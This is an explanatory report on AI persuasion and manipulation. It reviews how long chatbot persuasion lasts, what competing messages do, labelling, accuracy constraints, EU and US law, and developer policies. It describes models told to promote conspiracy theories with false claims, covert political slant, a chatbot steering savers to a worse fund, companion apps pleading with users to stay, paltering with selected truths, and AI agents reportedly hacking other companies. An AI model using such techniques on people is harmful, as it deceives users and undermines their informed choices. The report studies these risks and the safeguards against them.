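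Recommending something may take even less effort than arguing for it. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it. If half of the participants would have chosen that book anyway, the recommendation raised its share by 18 percentage points.

The 50-cent figure assumes that users have started a conversation on the subject, which they rarely did in the stealth experiment. A company would also risk losing customers. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert arguments made people drop out, since 81.2% of both the stealth group and the control group answered the final survey, but they were paying people to take part. A subscriber at $20 a month is worth $240 a year. On these assumptions, persuading people through the company's own assistant would be cheaper than texting them unless the company lost more than about one subscriber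 for every 14 people it persuaded.

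## How long the effects last and what opposing messages do

Estimates of the cost of changing someone's mind usually count people minutes after a conversation. If two-thirds of them change back before polling day, a texting campaign that paid $18.15 per changed mind has paid about $54 for each one that lasted. This matters little to a shop, because a customer can buy while still on the page. A health agency may need someone to keep an appointment next week, or to eat differently for years. In an election, the other side also has time to reply. The same experimental effect can therefore be worth much more to a seller than to a candidate.

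### How framing effects fade

Researchers first studied how long framing effects last using news articles, and their results conflicted. In 2000, Tewksbury and colleagues found that an article's framing still affected readers' views three weeks later, though less than at first. In 2003, Druckman and Nelson reported that the effects they measured had disappeared after ten days. A 2016 review, *How long do news framing effects last?*, found that most studies reported effects that lasted beyond the first exposure, but that how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames.

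Repeating a frame should help its effect last, because it keeps the same consideration easy to recall. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a difference a day makes?*, tested this on 1,324 people, using articles about Bulgaria and Romania, which had recently joined the European Union. One version described the economic opportunities the two countries offered and the other the risks. After 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks, some participants read a second article with the same frame, some read one with the opposite frame, and the rest read nothing more. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

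A second article with the same frame did not reliably strengthen the effect. After one day, opinions had moved by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which could be chance, and at other delays they did not always move in the expected direction. Among participants who knew more about politics, the effect accumulated somewhat when the gap was short. Because the researchers split the sample into 24 groups, they could easily have missed a modest benefit from repetition. The stealth chatbot study had a much larger sample, and its weekly surveys also found no build-up, though many of the chatbot's users rarely saw an argument.

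### Voters in three countries

A conversation with an AI might leave a deeper impression than an article. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. American participants named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and explained why. They then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Canadian and Polish experiments were similar but used only policy issues.

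*AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the American conversations moved people by nearly four points on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates. The table shows the effects on how people said they would vote. Each figure compares people who talked to the candidate's advocate with people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of both systems.

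| Election | Participants | Difference in intended vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | about 2,300 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Facts again accounted for much of the persuasive effect. In Canada, the standard version of the pro-Poilievre model raised the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre's party by 7.2 points, while a version instructed to avoid facts and evidence raised it by 2.5 points.

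The effects were probably smaller in the United States because people already knew a lot about the candidates and had strong feelings about them. Petrova also reports an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which a model arguing for the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. That figure is imprecise because the experiment had only 501 participants, divided among six groups.

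In the American study, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. This probably made the AI more persuasive. Voters would trust a campaign's own chatbot less if they knew who ran it.

Lin and colleagues questioned the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that 34% of the shift in their preferences during the conversation remained. About 16% of participants did not return. Assuming that they had all gone back to their original views lowered the estimate to 25%.

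This method detects small lasting effects well, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment because it also counts people whose views moved for reasons other than the AI's arguments. The researchers think such reasons are unlikely to matter over eight minutes. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups put the remaining effect at 26% of the original, but it could have been zero. For intended votes, the difference for Harris was 3.0 points, almost as large as on the first day, but the difference for Trump had disappeared. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the follow-up doesn't establish how much.

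### What remains after months

Other follow-ups found similar losses in the first month:

| Conversation | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, with a hidden bias (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, levers study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| College tuition for undocumented immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | 1 month | about 38% |
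| US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | over 1 month | 25% to 34% |
| UK policies, in the contest with expert humans (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from 2,782 people who rated their opinions again in September 2026. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. When people in the donation experiment faced a new decision four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave about 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers, a difference that could also be due to chance.

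The effects do not appear to fade at a steady rate. If a conversation kept 38% of its effect each month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.1 points after five months, which is below the lower end of the interval for the effect that actually remained. More likely, most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The studies used different models and subjects, so this is only a rough picture, but it means a campaign would do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote than to start early.

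Changes of mind that involve little scrutiny tend to fade faster. If the AI in the contest had succeeded only by sending more claims than people could think about, its effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers' effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this in the follow-up. The persistence of the AI's effect over months also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

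A campaign could try to offset the decay with repeated conversations. Suppose each one moves opinion by 10 points and 38% of any change remains a month later. If the effects add up fully, monthly conversations would eventually keep opinion between about 6 and 16 points above its starting level, with the peak just after each conversation. If each conversation only restores the original 10-point change, opinion would fall to 3.8 points above its starting level before the next one. Lecheler and de Vreese's results are closer to the second case, but they tested two short articles, and a chatbot can make new arguments each time.

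### When people hear both sides

The political scientist John Zaller argued in the 1990s that the media change opinion substantially only when their content consistently points one way, since conflicting messages cancel out. In 2004 Sniderman and Theriault tested a version of this by showing some people two opposing frames at once. These people were influenced less by the frames, and more by their own values, than people who saw only one. James Druckman found in the same year that framing effects shrank or vanished when people also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had read it.

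When opposing messages cancel out in this way, people return to the views they would have held anyway. This helps the side they already sympathize with and most hurts persuaders who work against their values.

Campaign messages usually arrive days or weeks apart, and the latest one then often has the most influence. When Lecheler and de Vreese followed an article about risks with one about opportunities, opinion moved significantly towards the second article at all four delays between them. When the opportunities article came first, this happened only after a delay of a week or two. The comparisons that showed a significant shift had just 21 to 41 people each. Participants also gave their opinions straight after the second article, when the first was up to two weeks old, so the result shows that a recent message outweighs an older one, but not which would have mattered more a month later.

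Some people hold on to the first message instead. Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that most people gave more weight to the latest of several competing messages because the effects of earlier ones had decayed. People who evaluated each message carefully as it came kept more stable opinions. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, they likewise found that people motivated to form a strong opinion from the first frame tended to defend it against later ones. Talking to an AI for ten minutes takes more thought than reading a short article, so it may create more of these early, firm opinions. If so, studies of articles would underestimate the advantage of the first campaign to reach a voter.

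An opponent can also attack the persuader rather than the argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on correcting people's misconceptions. In the stronger version of the experiment, participants rated the model 0.31 SD less persuasive than a control group did, and were 0.20 SD less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10 SD, and their support for politicians using AI to look up policy information fell by 0.24 SD. A party that tells voters its rival's chatbot is biased may therefore also make them warier of the party's own chatbot.

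### AI persuaders on opposing sides

In the AI experiments described so far, each person heard from only one persuader, but the results can still be used to estimate what would happen if two systems competed for different people. The pro-Harris conversations moved the gap between Harris and Trump by about 2.9 points in Harris's favor, and the pro-Trump conversations moved it by about 2.3 points in Trump's favor. If each system had talked to half of the voters, the two effects would have nearly cancelled out across the electorate, moving the gap by only about 0.3 points, even though no voter had heard both systems.

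Many people would still have changed how they voted, which matters to anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs the individual. It also matters if the systems mislead people, because a voter who hears only one side won't hear the other side correct it. In the American experiment, an automated fact-checker rated the pro-Trump model's opening messages much less accurate than the pro-Harris model's, and there was no opponent to point out the errors.

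Few voters would hear both sides from campaign chatbots that work by text message. If 1.7% of voters reply to each of two campaigns, and replying to one makes a person no more likely to reply to the other, only about 3 voters in 10,000 would talk to both. The real number is probably higher, because some people enjoy discussing politics, but most of those who answer would still hear only one side.

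### When competition fails to cancel

One campaign may have a more persuasive model than its opponent. In the levers study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and Grok-3 by 9.1. If opposing effects subtracted, the campaign with the better model would keep a 2.7-point advantage among people who heard both. Under the same assumption, the effects measured in the contest would give a campaign using AI a 5.6-point advantage over human persuaders, falling to 1.5 points some months later. But effects may not subtract this way, since people who hear two strong cases may go back to their own values and ignore a small difference in quality. An advantage in reach would be harder to counter, because the campaign with less reach could not respond to its opponent's arguments among people it never talked to.

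The second difficulty is that many people may rely on a single assistant. A political opponent can buy an advertisement next to a rival's, but cannot enter a private conversation between a user and a chatbot. Competing companies could slant their assistants in opposite directions, and the effects might cancel across the country, as they nearly did between Harris and Trump. But if people chose assistants that shared their politics, the slants would push the two camps further apart. Users also hear from friends, newspapers and candidates, which limits one assistant's influence on a prominent issue, but the assistant may be the only source they consult on an obscure ballot measure.

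People have the least protection from persuasion when they make private decisions such as purchases. Rival sellers argue for their own products, but hardly anyone pays to tell shoppers to buy nothing. In the savings experiment, a chatbot recommended the worse of two index funds, and no second adviser disagreed. Participants also decided straight after the advice, so its effect had no time to fade. Health decisions vary more, because an agency promoting a vaccine may face organised opponents, while one promoting exercise mostly has to overcome people's habits.

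### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to talk to an AI arguing one side of an issue, an AI arguing the other, both, or neither. People assigned to both would talk to them in random order, either on the same day or several weeks apart. Some pairs of AIs would be equally persuasive and others would not. Another group would talk to an AI arguing the same side every few weeks, to test whether repetition does more than restore whatever effect has faded.

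The researchers would need to ask for people's opinions long after the last conversation as well as right after it. Otherwise, the last persuader would seem more effective only because it came last. The researchers would also record what people did. Public records show whether someone voted but not for whom, so a study of elections would have to rely partly on people's own reports. A study of shopping could track purchases and returns.

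The main obstacle is sample size. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a study needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting difference of one point. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce this to about 3,500 if those opinions had a correlation of 0.8 with later ones. A study that needed eight groups of this smaller size would have to recruit about 37,000 people if a quarter of them failed to return.

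## Which laws and safeguards reduce manipulation

Opposing messages protect people only partly, and least in private decisions. Governments and AI companies have therefore tried labelling AI-written messages, making models more accurate and banning some techniques. Experiments provide more support for accuracy requirements than for labels. The main legal ban on manipulation sets a high threshold and so far has little record of enforcement.

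### Labels

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. In the United States, Congress did not pass two similar bills introduced in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Supporters of labels hope, among other things, that people will be more sceptical of a message if they know AI wrote it.

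Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each person read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

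On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Messages labelled as AI moved it 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those attributed to a human (−2.89 to 0.80), and either difference could be due to chance. Even at the lower end of the first interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

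The word "expert" in the label may have given the AI extra authority, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, so readers had little reason to distrust them. A label without that word might reduce persuasion more if the message still contained errors.

Labels have a clearer effect on fake images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated pictures. Every label they tried reduced belief in the posts' claims. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27, but the "AI-generated" label did not detectably change people's willingness to share the posts.

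Labels that identify AI-generated content are better suited to fabricated evidence than to persuasive text. A photograph persuades because it seems to record an event, and people lose that reason to believe it when they learn that a machine made it. An argument about paying athletes, however, is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to put machine-readable marks on the output of older generative systems (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). These marks may help platforms find AI content, but they do not warn readers who cannot see them.

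### Models that have to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a safeguard that changes the message itself. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers had told the model either to promote or to rebut the theory. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale, and how many of the model's claims an automated fact-checker rated false when the model promoted the theory.

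| Model | Rise when promoting | Fall when rebutting | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

The models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Rebuttals produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard a rebuttal moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the theory promoted. But participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

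GPT-4o's standard safeguards made no detectable difference to how well it promoted conspiracy theories. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the average increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the model's rebuttals stayed about as persuasive as before. With this instruction, the model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest to produce the overall average. Weaker arguments therefore account for slightly more than half of the drop from 11.9 points, and the model's failure to argue as instructed accounts for the rest.

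GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, although the researchers left out the accuracy instruction and allowed it to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and declined to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points in that group. Developers can evidently build this safeguard into a capable model, but an operator who wants to deceive people can choose a model without it.

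Correction also worked. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that the new beliefs could be reversed, but the conditions were favorable because the correction came immediately and covered the specific claims each person had heard. A dishonest operator would not issue a correction, and outsiders rarely know what a chatbot has said in private.

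People were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. The share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard a rebuttal, but rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, after they heard the theory promoted. Nobody published anything, but if people behave this way online, false beliefs that people get from AI may spread less than the changes in private belief would indicate.

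### Why accuracy is not enough

A version of GPT-4o that was required to be accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories, by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model can list suspicious facts about an event and leave out their innocent explanations.

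Fact-checkers usually examine one claim at a time, so they can miss a message that misleads through what it omits. Loss framing is even harder to catch because it can be accurate. Both wordings of the disease problem are true, and so is the warning in Sunstein's example that a tiny risk will triple.

A stricter rule could require the evidence to support the message's conclusion as well as its individual claims. That would work for most conspiracy theories but not for universal basic income, where people who know the same facts disagree. On such questions, a rule could at most require a model to mention the main opposing considerations, and somebody would have to decide what those are.

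### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
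3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban thus requires both process harm and outcome harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even if a company did not intend to manipulate anyone, and it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques during training. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

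Selective truths could meet the second and third conditions. The European Commission points out that the court has held in consumer law cases that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision. The fourth condition, that significant harm is likely, is harder to meet. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to cause such harm.

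Most of the AI systems in the experiments would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, if companies used them on the public. The covert arguments about universal basic income barely changed opinions, and the companion apps' messages urging users to stay kept them for about a minute. The chatbot that recommended the worse index fund is closer to what the ban covers because it changed decisions and cost people money, but higher fees might not count as significant harm. Consumer law is more likely to apply to that chatbot, because it requires only that a misleading practice be likely to change an average customer's decision.

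The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's threshold as high and partly subjective. Political profiling, in its example, could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. Mass persuasion is especially hard to fit under the ban because, although regulators can consider scale when they judge harm, they must also find more than a minor influence on behaviour. An average effect of one percentage point looks minor, even if it comes from a few people who changed their minds completely.

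### The code for powerful models, and enforcement

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers AI models rather than particular uses of them. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation it covers is the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do. The code suits mass persuasion better than Article 5 does, because a developer has to consider the risk before anyone proves harm to a particular person. But signing the code is voluntary, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

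Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The first test of these powers concerns incidents at AI laboratories rather than manipulation, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and says lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. National authorities mainly enforce Article 5.

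Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may prove more useful against a politically slanted assistant. It requires the largest digital services to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including those from intentional manipulation of the service. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of services that face these stricter rules (BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026)). A regulator could therefore ask a company how it checks its chatbot for political slant, without first having to find a user harmed by it.

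### American rules

American rules mostly deal with specific deceptions. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the law on robocalls, which generally requires the recipient's consent, covers AI-generated voices. By 2025 more than half of the states had laws on deepfakes in political messages, many of which require a disclosure. These rules would not stop a campaign chatbot from arguing with accurate but selected facts. The First Amendment also limits what states can regulate. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material.

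New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots, with laws that took effect in November 2025 and January 2026. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. California requires a disclosure where users might otherwise be misled, and break reminders for users known to be minors. Both states require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, which is the most serious danger. Like labels, the reminders that a companion is not human rely on that knowledge to protect users, but a user who already has it may still stay in response to a plea not to go.

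### What the developers promise

Of the three leading Western developers, Google DeepMind has the most explicit policy on manipulation. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes when a model's abilities call for extra protection. A model would reach the threshold if people could misuse it to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

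OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, but the company dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version. It said it would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its rules at that time allowed a model to write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but not material tailored to exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups.

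Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in 2025, because the company thought researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. The company's usage rules prohibit influence operations. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

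A capability threshold covers only powerful manipulation, whereas a rule about conduct can forbid attempts that would fail. OpenAI's rule on tailored material targets a technique that has added little to persuasion in most large experiments. Written policies are also a poor guide to how models behave. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory as instructed in 97% of conversations and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. These results cover one task and one model from each company, so they cannot rank the companies, but they show why outsiders should test models as well as read policies.

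### Defences for readers

Doctors, agencies and chatbots can weaken a framing effect by giving both descriptions at once, as Druckman's experiments suggest. This works best for equivalence framing, where the second description follows from the first. A message that frames an issue in terms of free speech has no single counterpart, though a reader can ask a chatbot for the best case against it.

Absolute numbers help people judge frightening comparisons. In 1995 a British safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later cited an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The absolute figures would have shown how small the danger was. But a communicator can choose which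 absolute figure to give. A 1% chance of flooding each year is also an 18% chance over 20 years, which sounds much more alarming.

Warnings seem to work better when they identify a problem with the message. In the savings experiment, disclosing that a bank could profit from the chatbot's advice made no measurable difference. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, labeling an image as AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But someone has to find misleading content before labeling it, which is much harder in private conversations.

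Experience with AI may also offer some protection. Across four experiments that Costello and colleagues combined, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so this does not show that using AI made them resistant.

### Honest health campaigns and political speech

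A ban on all frightening or loss-framed messages would also stop accurate warnings about smoking. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* tests AI for this kind of work and compares messages with different emotional appeals. The EU's rules can permit such campaigns. The European Commission treats appeals to emotion as lawful persuasion when the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves.

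Labelling rules can do more damage to honest campaigns, such as a health agency's, than to covert propaganda, because covert propagandists won't obey them. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that disclosing the use of AI at the start of a public health message made the message less credible and led people to retain 17% less of its information, though it preserved the credibility of the institution behind the message. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that such labels make people doubt even true headlines, because they assume that AI did all the work. The Debrief describes a study in which disclosure lowered the credibility of correct information and raised that of misinformation. But the evidence is mixed, since Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on how accurate people thought a message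 was.

An accuracy requirement is fairer to them, because it weakened false persuasion far more than true persuasion. But it gives someone the power to decide what is accurate. Judging accuracy was mostly easy in the conspiracy experiments, because the automated fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true. Political claims are seldom so clear. A company that stopped its model from arguing for positions the company considered false could silence a legitimate minority view, and users would have no vote on the decision.

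Rules on targeting can also stop more speech than legislators intended. An EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025 lets online political advertisers target people only with personal data that those people have provided and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, so candidates lost ordinary advertisements along with targeted ones. A rule against false claims and hidden sponsors would not have restricted ordinary advertisements, but it would also have allowed a campaign to mislead voters with carefully chosen facts.
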